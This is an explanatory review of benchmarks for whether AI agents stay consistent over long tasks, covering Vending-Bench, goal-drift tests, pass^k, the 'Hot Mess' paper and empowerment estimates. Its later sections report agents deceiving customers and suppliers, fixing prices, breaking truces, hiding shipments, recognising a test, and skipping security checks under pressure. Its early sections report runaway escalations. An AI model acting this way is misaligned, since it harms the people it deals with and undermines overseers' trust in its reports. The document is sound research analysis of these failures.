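The person worked for five hours with no preparation. Sonnet made more on average, but the comparison is uneven because the person reached only day 67 in that time, while o3-mini's simulations ran for up to 222 days. The person thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they tried. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one run how much people's results vary.

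A high average could also hide unreliable behaviour. Sonnet's net worth ended above its starting $500 in three of its five runs, while o3-mini's did so in four of five, although o3-mini made far less money. Much of the net worth was unsold stock. Only one of these ten runs ended with more than $500 in cash, and it was not the run with the highest net worth. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from its own storage, and the score included the accumulating stock at its full wholesale price.

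### How one run collapsed

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. It started to go wrong when the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived. In most of the failed runs, this happened because a supplier's confirmation gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent treated the products as already in storage, although they were due later in the day. It told its assistant to stock the machine, and the assistant reported an error because there was nothing to stock.

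Sonnet could have solved the problem by checking again the next morning, but it treated the problem as a system failure. It also got a rule wrong, treating ten days without sales as the condition for the business to fail, when the real condition was ten days without paying the fee. With more than $470 still in its account, it searched for an emergency contact, emailed an executive team that did not exist and announced that the business was closing.

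The $2 fee continued, and Sonnet reported it to the FBI's cybercrime division as theft from a closed business. When the software prompted it to continue its mission, it replied that the business was dead and no mission could continue. It kept giving similar, increasingly strange answers for hundreds of messages.

Sonnet's picture of the situation was the first of the four parts of long-horizon consistency to fail. Its emails to executives make some sense for an agent that believes its supplies have vanished and time is running out. It abandoned the goal of running a profitable machine only later, when its context was already full of its own messages about a catastrophe. Those messages may have made recovery less likely, much as a history of wrong totals led the models tested by Sinha and colleagues to make more mistakes.

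Other models made the same initial mistake and reacted differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action with deadlines that shrank to one second. The supplier had sent the products, but Haiku had checked its inventory only once, before they arrived. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing out the names of its tools instead of using them and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

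Recovery was rare but possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure and wrote hundreds of messages about boredom and existential dread. It then reread an old email and found that the date was later than its attempt to restock. The products had been there all along, and it went on to sell some of them.

### Whether memory was the problem

To test whether such failures happen because the agent's context is too small, Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with contexts of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with more context did worse, and all three versions used their note-taking tools about equally.

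This suggests that more context would not have fixed the problem, at least for GPT-4o mini. The experiment used one small model from 2024, with five runs per setting and widely varying results, so it doesn't show that more context is harmful in general.

Backlund and Petersson also compared the day each model's sales stopped with the day its context filled up. The correlation was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. They conclude that the growing input length alone cannot explain the decline.

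That figure is calculated from nine pairs of averages, one for each model, and is mostly due to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 on average, while its context filled on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even this higher correlation doesn't prove that a full context causes failure. An agent that writes little each day fills its context later and also gets through more days before it runs out of messages, which could be enough to make the two dates rise together.

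For seven of the nine models, sales stopped between 2 and 51 days after the context had filled. Backlund and Petersson argue that a longer input can't have caused these failures, because the input was no longer growing by then. But once the context is full, the software starts to drop the oldest text, so the agents may have failed because they had lost something they needed.

The records of individual runs are more informative than the correlation. Many show agents misreading a date or failing to check an inventory, and a larger context window would not have helped with either. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read one back, so the summaries were useless as memory, though writing them may have helped it think.

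### A harder test, and the scores in 2026

In November 2025, Andon Labs released a successor, which Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes as drawing on the company's experience with real vending machines.

| | Vending-Bench | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a run | Up to 2,000 messages | One simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages |
| Starting money and daily fee | $500 and $2 | $500 and $2 |
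| Suppliers | Answer emails and deliver within days | May overcharge, switch the goods, deliver late or go out of business |
| Customers | Buy products | Buy products and demand refunds |
| Planning tools | Notes and databases | Better notes, and reminders |
| Score | Cash and unsold stock | Money in the bank |

An agent writes between 60 and 100 million tokens in a simulated year. According to an online summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, it can see at most 69,000 tokens at once, about a thousandth of the year's total. Whatever the exact limit, the agent has to rely on its notes and inbox to recall anything it promised months earlier.

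In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was first on Andon Labs' leaderboard. A day later, Andon Labs published results for three newer models in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The table combines both sets of results. Each figure is an average over five or six runs in which the agent had no competitors.

| Rank | Model | Mean final bank balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
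| 2nd | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| 3rd | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| 4th | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| 5th | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| 6th | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| 7th | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, but Andon Labs gives a margin of error of about $2,100 for Opus 5's score. Over the longer term, the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by about $822 a month, while METR's time horizons kept doubling. The two trends can differ because one measures money and the other measures task length, and an agent that can work reliably for twice as long doesn't necessarily earn twice as much.

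Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* mentions an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, and concludes that the best models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. On that estimate, Astra earns about a quarter of what a skilled person could. But Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 from what good decisions would bring in, and nobody has measured a person earning it. The only human result Backlund and Petersson report is the $844, from an easier test with different scoring.

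MerchantBench, one of several other simulated businesses from 2026, does compare agents with people, and its best agent reached 27.3% of the human mean. This is better evidence that people still have an advantage in running a business, but it can't confirm the $63,000 because it comes from a different simulation. The group also includes YC-Bench, CEO-Bench, RetailBench and AutoVend.

### Scores in competition

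Vending-Bench Arena is a version of Vending-Bench 2 in which several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and send money, but each has its own score. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that in a July round the agents knew their rivals were also AI systems, but human names hid which model ran each machine. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Over four games in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930.

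These figures can't be compared directly with the scores of agents working alone. Opus 5 made $11,182 by itself and about $7,000 against two rivals in July's competition, where it had to share customers and respond to other machines' prices. There is no reason to think it was any less consistent in the competition. An agent's Arena score also depends on its rivals, so results from July and September can't be put in one ranking either.

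### What the final balance measures

Vending-Bench began as a test of coherence, the sources' usual word for long-horizon consistency. When Claude Opus 4.6 set a new record of $8,018 in February 2026, Andon Labs wrote that the best models "don't struggle with this anymore", in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*. The company attributed the record to the model's skill at things like negotiating and setting prices.

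A small example shows how much these skills can matter. Suppose a can of soda sells for $2 and customers buy ten a day. One agent pays its supplier $1 per can, keeps the slot full all year, and makes $10 a day, or $3,650 in total. Another agent persuades its supplier to accept 80 cents and makes $12 a day. It could leave the slot empty for 60 days and still finish ahead, with $3,660.

Raising the price would not help the first agent catch up, because at $2.40 it would sell seven cans and make $9.80 a day. So an agent that forgets about part of its machine for two months can beat one that never forgets anything, because of one good email at the start of the year.

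The balance is still some evidence of consistency. An agent that stops trading on day 18 can't make $15,000, so a high score rules out the worst collapses. Andon Labs also reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. Grok 4.3 finished its year with an average of $35, but the balance alone doesn't show whether it lost track of its business or ran it badly.

The balance is therefore informative about consistency mainly when it is high, and it is a poor way to compare two models that both get through the year. A better comparison would count specific lapses, such as days when a slot was empty despite stock in storage, duplicate orders, and broken promises to suppliers, all of which the simulation could record. Publishing each model's worst run, as Backlund and Petersson did in 2025, would also help, because one disaster in five runs matters a great deal to a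 shop owner but may barely affect the mean.

Andon Labs' website also offers a geometric mean as an alternative to the ordinary average, which gives less weight to bad runs. If an agent makes $10,000 in four runs and $100 in the fifth, its ordinary average is $8,020 and its geometric mean is about $3,980. An agent that makes $8,020 in every run scores $8,020 on both measures.

### Invented prices and broken truces

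Agents told to do whatever it takes to make money have also used methods that few owners would want. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6 reached its record partly by falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in the Arena, Opus 4.6 got its competitors to fix prices and deliberately sent them to expensive suppliers, but denied this months later.

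Later models showed some of the same behavior. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with other agents, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Across six runs in the Arena, Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 in total. GPT-5.6 Sol won even though it gave back $655. At one point Opus 5 ignored customers' emails on the grounds that doing so carried no clear penalty.

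Opus 5.5 behaved better towards its rivals. It considered colluding with them about thirty times and never did. But it still lied to suppliers. On day 200 of one run, it gave a new supplier false figures for its previous distributor's prices, each about 21% lower than what it had paid.

A false price could also be an honest mistake, since models often misremember prices. Andon Labs therefore calls a false statement a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Tests of consistency also need to distinguish memory failures from deliberate choices. An agent that breaks a truce may have forgotten it, but if it remembered the truce and broke it to gain customers, it may be pursuing its goal very consistently.

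Either way, the agent doesn't keep its commitment, and its bank balance reflects only the financial result, which can even be better because of the breach. The instructions for Vending-Bench 2 tell the agent that it will be judged solely on its bank balance, so keeping a costly promise lowers its score. If keeping commitments is part of long-horizon consistency, the benchmark sometimes penalises that part. Information that an agent retains can also prolong misconduct. For example, Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to conceal duplicate shipments from suppliers.

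Andon Labs found no lies by GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest score of all, so high scores do not appear to require deception. The evidence from the Claude models is harder to interpret. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 was much less deceptive than its predecessors and also did worse. Honesty may have lowered its score, but Petersson gives another reason in a comment that Backlist reproduces. He says Opus 4.8 was not robust against adversarial agents, a weakness that a model could overcome without becoming deceptive.

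### Agents that recognise the test

The simulation measures how an agent runs a business only if the agent treats it as a business. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, published in November 2026 by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports a case where the agent did not. According to Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the simulation as a test and recalled the original paper, including that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales.

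Throughout the simulated year, the model responded to events as if they were tricks. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible set-up and customer complaints as test questions. This was partly right, because the public description of Vending-Bench 2 mentions suppliers that cheat or close and customers who demand refunds. The model also bought in quantities too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and finished 12th.

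The model's suspicion may have made it cautious, but the report doesn't prove this. A model that knows the paper could also do better than it would in a real business, because it knows how the simulated customers' demand works. In both cases, the balance measures how the model behaves when it suspects or knows it is being tested. This problem will probably get worse as more training data includes descriptions of the benchmark.

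### Real machines and a real shop

Andon Labs has also tested agents outside simulations. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents were by then running seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and where to buy, while people could restock the machines and help with orders for a fee. In Project Vend, a collaboration with Anthropic, a Claude model ran a machine in Anthropic's office. Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes it as plagued by hallucinations.

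The biggest difference from the original simulation was that real customers could talk to the agent and ask for anything, while simulated customers could only choose whether to buy a product. In December 2025, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version in which one agent ran a kiosk in the newsroom and another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and was ruined after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

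Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast episode with Backlund and Petersson, describes real people as "out of distribution" for agents from simulations because they behave in ways the simulation never included. One example is a manipulated election for the machine's chief executive. An agent that forgets nothing can still fail in such cases if it believes whatever a customer tells it.

Real deployments are not controlled experiments, because staff step in when something goes wrong and nobody can repeat the same year five times. But they can reveal failures that a simulation cannot produce. The clearest example comes from Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened on 1 April 2026. An agent called Luna, which runs on Claude models, chose the products, interviewed about 20 applicants and hired the staff with a budget of $100,000.

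Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna let this continue for months. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and the company's staff reviewed and carried out the decision.

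In the vending simulation, the agent gets a message every morning listing its sales and any new email, which reminds it that it is running a business. At Andon Market, nothing reminded the agent of the policy when there was a late arrival. The rule was in the agent's memory, but the agent didn't look for it until a person prompted it to.

The reminder does not seem to have had a lasting effect on how Luna dealt with lateness either. In a separate incident in July, an employee wrote that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue".

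## Tests of whether an agent keeps its goal and repeats its behaviour

An agent can pursue the right goal badly, so a low bank balance or a forgotten policy doesn't show whether it has abandoned its goal. To test whether an agent keeps its goal, researchers need a task in which two goals require visibly different actions. They can then give the agent one goal, push it towards the other and record what it does. They use the term *goal drift* for an agent's departure from its original goal over time without an instruction to change it.

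### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language-model agents manage an investment fund in a simulated stock market. The system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, gave each agent a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Some stocks suited that goal, and others suited the competing goal of maximising profit. At each simulated three-month step, the agent saw new prices and could buy and sell.

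The pressure came from news about more successful rivals, emails from unhappy investors and staff, and distracting technical questions. If the agent started buying the wrong stocks, it received articles praising its new strategy. No message contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

Arike and colleagues scored both what the agent bought and what it failed to sell:

drift through action = φ_b − φ_e

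drift through inaction = ψ_e − ψ_b

Here φ is the share of the available money the agent put into stocks suiting its goal, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio that was still in stocks suiting the other goal. The letter e marks the test run, and b marks a baseline run with no pressure and no earlier goal. Negative results count as zero. If an agent put 80% of its money into low-emission stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift through action is 0.2. Subtracting the baseline keeps ordinary incompetence out of the score, but it also gives a score of zero to an agent that ignored its goal from the first day.

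The researchers tested four models from 2024 with 20 random seeds each. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift through action over 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should completely ignore the other one.

In a harder version, the instructions told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in any of 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens of seeking profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

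The drift does not seem to come from the growing distance between the instructions and the decision, since it was mostly much lower when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token. When they replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. This evidence is weak, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies gibberish also can't buy anything, so it gets the maximum drift score without having adopted another goal.

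### Drift inherited from another agent

Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future models, because it was already too easy for Sonnet. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Inherited Goal Drift* that the original version had become easy. Apart from small fluctuations, none of the five models they tested (GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) drifted in 30 steps of pressure.

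Each model then managed the fund for ten more steps after receiving the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued to drift. The versions of Gemini and Sonnet that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it, and only GPT-5.1 did when the transcript included a 32-step temporary goal. The models that failed typically spent new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

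Unclear instructions explain some of this. GPT-5-mini also had trouble when the prompt did not specify that its budget included stocks it already held, and recovered once the prompt did. Results also varied by setting, and in a simulated emergency room most of the newer models recovered fully from an inherited history.

Inherited drift resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in long sums, where a model makes more errors when its history is full of them. The difference is that in inherited drift, another model made the earlier errors. A shop owner who replaces an agent's model but keeps its records could therefore pass the old model's drift to the new one.

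Newer models can also drift without a misleading history if the pressure appeals to values they learned in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents by giving them a rule and 12 programming tasks in random order, with comments in the code that opposed the rule. When the rule was to skip a security check to save time, GPT-5 mini broke it more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. When the rule required the check and the comments favoured speed, there was hardly any drift. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception to the general pattern, because it stopped anonymising personal data when comments said that this made the results less accurate.

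Agents can also drift from their goals without outside pressure. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that start to pursue a step towards the goal instead of the goal itself. For example, an agent may keep searching after finding the key information, or an agent that checks other agents' work may reject answers that are already good enough.

So models from 2025 resist simple pressure much better than those from 2024, but they can still drift.

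### Succeeding every time

An agent that never drifts from its goal may still succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced a measure of this consistency called *pass^k*, the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of them succeeds. Both equal the average success rate when k = 1, but as k grows, pass^k tends to fall and pass@k tends to rise.

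| Agent with 80% average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 17% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the rest | 51% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% on four tasks in five, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% |

If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With eight successes in ten attempts, for example, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 62%. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 98%.

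τ-bench itself consists of customer-service conversations in which an agent has to change a flight or process a return, for instance, while following company rules. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded at 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but had a pass^8 of only 25%. Even that is far more than the 2% it would have had with a 61% chance on every task, so it must have been much more reliable at some tasks than at others.

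Current models still show large gaps between solving a task once and solving it every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but its pass^20, the share solved on all 20 attempts, was 18%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success, at 58%, but second on pass^20, at 47%, behind Claude Opus 5 at 48%. Kimi might suit someone who can check each result and discard the bad ones, but Astra would be better for an agent that emails customers without review.

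These pass^20 figures slightly overstate consistency because they come from raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task that a model solved in 19 of 20 attempts still counts as 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of a success. GPT-5.2's pass^20 calculated this way is 11.8%, although it solved only 44 tasks (8.7%) on all 20 attempts.

Repeatability also varies with the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at analytical tasks in the categories "go", "divert" and "stop". GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3 on the "stop" tasks, so on each one it either succeeded all three times or failed all three times. GLM-5.3-Flash was steadier on "go" tasks than on "stop" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 was steadier on "stop" tasks.

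An average can also hide changes in which tasks an agent does reliably. If an update makes an agent reliable at 12 more tasks but unreliable at 10 it used to do reliably, the total rises by two, but anyone who depended on the agent for those 10 is worse off. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore examines each task individually, using a statistical test that compares how many tasks became reliable with how many stopped being reliable.

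### Failing the same way or differently

Since pass^k counts only successes, it gives zero both to an agent that always makes the same mistake and to one that makes a new mistake every time. Statisticians separate these by dividing error into *bias*, how far the average result is from the right one, and *variance*, how much results differ from one another. If error means the average squared distance from the right result, then

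error = bias² + variance

Suppose a shop needs 40 chairs and three agents place the order many times.

| What the agent orders | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 30 or 50, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 40 or 60, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) call the share in the last column *error-incoherence*. They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probability the model gave each answer.

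Error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared the longer and shorter attempts at each question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, but about equally accurate.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose slightly with size, and the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of several sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both bias and variance were lower in larger models, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

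In one experiment, averaging groups of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to group size but didn't change bias. This works for exam questions, but once an agent has sent an order, it usually can't average that action with other attempts.

### What "incoherence" leaves out

Much of the criticism of the "Hot Mess" paper concerns its use of the word "incoherent". RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that a model with tiny errors counts as highly incoherent if most of that error is variance, and that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent.

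Hägele and colleagues' scoring of software repairs illustrates this problem. Suppose an agent passes a single test with probability p, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. Then bias² is (1 − p)², variance is p(1 − p), and the error is 1 − p. Error-incoherence, which is variance divided by error, therefore equals p, the success rate. An agent that improves from a 50% success rate to 90% counts as more incoherent, although it fails only a fifth as often. With many tests, the result also depends on how the successes are spread among them.

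A co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI* conceded in the discussion of RobertM's post that "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The ICLR abstract uses "incoherence", and a revised version uses "error-incoherence". RobertM also objected that in most of the experiments, incoherence stays the same or falls as models get larger. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that the effect of length is much more robust than any effect of model size.

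The finding about length may have another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, not because models lose track of the task.

Variance can also have several causes. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes agents that lose track of important information in a long context, agents that never look for it, and agents that have it but weigh it wrongly. The post proposes repeating the crucial information just before the decision. If that fixes the mistake, the agent had lost track of it. The post predicts that losing track of information is the main cause of incoherence in long tasks, but reports no experiment.

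### Steering towards the wrong place

The difference between bias and variance matters for control over the future because consistent actions add up. Suppose an agent changes a shop's prices by one cent 100 times. If it wrongly aims for the lowest possible prices, it lowers them by a dollar. If it raises or lowers them at random, the prices typically end up about ten cents from where they started. The agent with the wrong aim is steering in Flint's sense, because it lowers the prices again when the owner puts them back up. The erratic agent has no target to return to after such a change.

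An erratic agent can still do lasting harm. If it deletes the shop's customer records once, it has determined an important part of the future without pursuing any goal. But more time and resources help an agent with a stable wrong aim much more than an erratic one.

Error-incoherence does not reliably distinguish these two agents, because it compares separate runs. Suppose an agent chooses at random, at the start of each run, whether to aim for high or low prices, then sticks to its choice. Prices end a dollar up in half the runs and a dollar down in the rest. If the owner wanted prices unchanged, the bias is zero and all the error is variance, so error-incoherence is 100%, even though the agent keeps the same goal throughout each run. To detect this, researchers would also have to measure whether the errors within each run are in the same direction. The paper acknowledges that it did not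 do this.

Sohl-Dickstein argues that copies of a model are less dangerous when their aims differ than when they all share a wrong aim. This is plausible when many copies act at once, because their efforts may partly cancel out. It is less reassuring when a single run can do irreversible damage.

### Drift or a good reason to change

An agent should also be able to change course when its instructions or circumstances change. Menon and colleagues tested this by reversing the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. In another test, they left the system prompt unchanged and added a user message that contradicted it. The table combines these results with those for models that took over from GPT-4o mini.

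| Model | After inheriting a drifting run | When the system prompt changed | When a user contradicted the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal | Followed the system prompt in every run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Continued to drift | Adopted the new goal | Usually followed the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued to drift | Kept the old goal | Followed the system prompt more often than Gemini |

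Qwen3 kept the old goal after the people in charge had changed it, which is as much a failure as drift. Gemini adopted the new goal when it should have, but it also changed what it was doing when a user with less authority told it to. Only the two GPT models followed the system prompt in all three cases. A test with only pressure to change could not have shown whether an agent was following its instructions or was just inflexible.

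Messages that are not instructions are harder to judge. One email in the investment test warns that the fund will lose its clients unless returns improve. A collapsed fund can't reduce anyone's emissions, so buying some profitable stocks might be a sensible way to pursue the original goal. The score still counts each of these purchases as drift. The firmer prompt tells the agent to ignore profit entirely, which leaves little room for that interpretation. This may be one reason drift fell so much when Arike and colleagues used that prompt.

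In the emergency-room test, the agent has instructions to treat insured patients first. Part of the pressure to treat the sickest first comes from the deaths of critical patients, each of whom has a 20% chance of dying at every step. An agent that moves a dying patient ahead of an insured one with a sprained ankle gets a higher drift score because it has departed from its instructions, even though many people would want it to do so.

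The comments in Saebo and colleagues' coding tasks range from mild tips from a colleague to notices in capital letters that the legal department has forbidden what the agent's rule requires. A careful programmer who found such a notice would probably ask whether the rule still applied before going on, rather than simply obey the notice, since anyone able to edit the code could have written it. But the scoring covers only which option the agent put in its code, and leaves out any step at which it refuses to act. An agent that breaks the rule therefore scores the same whether or not it tells its user why, and an agent gets no credit for refusing to continue until someone confirms the rule.

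Researchers could improve these tests by sending the same message from different people. An agent told to minimise emissions should keep doing so when an unhappy investor asks for higher profits, but change its goal when the fund's owner sends the same request. Researchers could also let the agent ask a question before acting, and score whether it asks when the sender's authority is unclear.

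## Whether the tests measure control over the future

Tests of consistency measure how steadily an agent behaves or how well it does, but not how much of the future depends on the agent. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) try to measure that influence directly in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. Their method, EELMA, estimates it from records of the text an agent received and the actions it took.

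### Estimating influence from an agent's records

EELMA estimates *effective empowerment*, a term that Myers, Ellis and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), where they trained AI assistants to increase a human partner's influence. Unlike ordinary empowerment, effective empowerment covers only the policy an agent actually follows, so researchers can estimate it from records of what the agent did. Song and colleagues define it as

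E = average of I(a_t ; s_* | s_t) over the states the agent visits

Here s_t is the current state, a_t is the agent's action, and s_* is a later state. The delay between them is random and lasts k steps with probability (1 − γ)γ^k. If γ is 0.9, the value in one of their calculations, the average delay is nine steps, and only about one delay in 200 lasts 50 steps or more. With a γ like this, the measure mostly covers the near future.

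In a small world, one can count how often each action leads to each later state. Counting fails with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" look like different states. EELMA therefore converts each text into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then trains two scoring functions to pick out the real later observation from a batch taken from other runs. One function uses only the current observation o, and the other also uses the action a. The estimate is the average difference between their scores:

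estimate = average of [score(o, a, o_*) − score(o, o_*)]

If knowing the action makes the later observation o_* twice as likely, that case contributes about 1 bit.

Song and colleagues checked EELMA in grids with boxes and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods, where they could also calculate the values by counting. The rank correlations between the estimated and counted values were 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means the same order. The results were harder to interpret when a language model reworded the observations. They report a typical error of 0.127 bits for the reworded Tower of Hanoi, but an appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits where the correct average was 0.295. That gap of 0.27 is too large for a typical error of 0.127, unless the two figures come from different runs or weight the states differently.

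They also expected effective empowerment to track how well agents do across many goals. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, it correlated with reward at 0.83 to 0.94 on three types of site but showed no clear relationship with reward on the shopping site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, did worse. Each type of site had results from only four models, so one outstanding model can produce a high correlation. The results for three of the models on WebArena's copy of Reddit show how much the ranking can depend on the measure.

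| Model | Tasks completed | Reward, reduced for each step taken | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| GPT-4o mini | 5% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |

The model that completed the most tasks scored lowest on empowerment. Its successful runs took about 20 steps, compared with 14 for GPT-4o, so its reward was also lower. Empowerment is an odd choice for testing long-horizon consistency, because an agent that keeps working and finishes late scores badly on it.

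The estimates also count trivial differences between futures. On τ-bench's retail tasks, where three Qwen models succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, the smaller models scored higher on empowerment. They generated invalid commands that produced varied error messages, so their actions predicted the responses they received.

### What memory adds

Song and colleagues varied how many of its previous responses the model could see. In the Tower of Hanoi, empowerment rose from about 0.3 bits with none to about 0.4 bits with the last three. The extra memory may have helped the model stick to a plan. The model did not need it to keep track of the goal or the state of the puzzle, because the prompt showed the current and target positions at every step.

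Memory mattered much more in a version of WebArena where the agent had to find a username and password on one page and enter them on another. GPT-4o logged in during 137 of 182 runs with one previous step in memory, and in none of 20 runs without it. GPT-4o mini failed in all 182 of its runs with the same memory, so memory alone was not enough. EELMA gave higher scores to entering a valid password than to entering an invalid one, although logging in earned no reward. It can therefore identify some actions that open up many later possibilities without anyone labelling them first.

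### When perfect consistency scores zero

Suppose an agent always walks to the right-hand end of a corridor. Its position determines its action, so knowing the action doesn't help an observer predict where it will go next. Its effective empowerment is therefore 0 bits even though it reaches its goal every time, just as it is for the person who always presses "up". An agent that moves left or right at random has 1 bit of effective empowerment over its next position.

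The measure becomes meaningful again when the agent has different goals in different runs. Song and colleagues used random target positions and a range of web tasks, and gave EELMA no information about which goal the agent had, so the same position could lead to different actions. Myers and colleagues also assume a wide spread of goals when they prove, under further assumptions, that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on average reward. It sets no upper bound, so an agent can have high reward and no effective empowerment.

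But averaging over steps still understates persistence. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 21 cells and is equally likely to be sent to either end. Its first move gives 1 bit of information about where it will finish. The other nine moves give none, because its position already shows which way it is going. The average is 0.1 bits per move, compared with 0.5 in a corridor of five cells, where the agent keeps its goal for only two moves.

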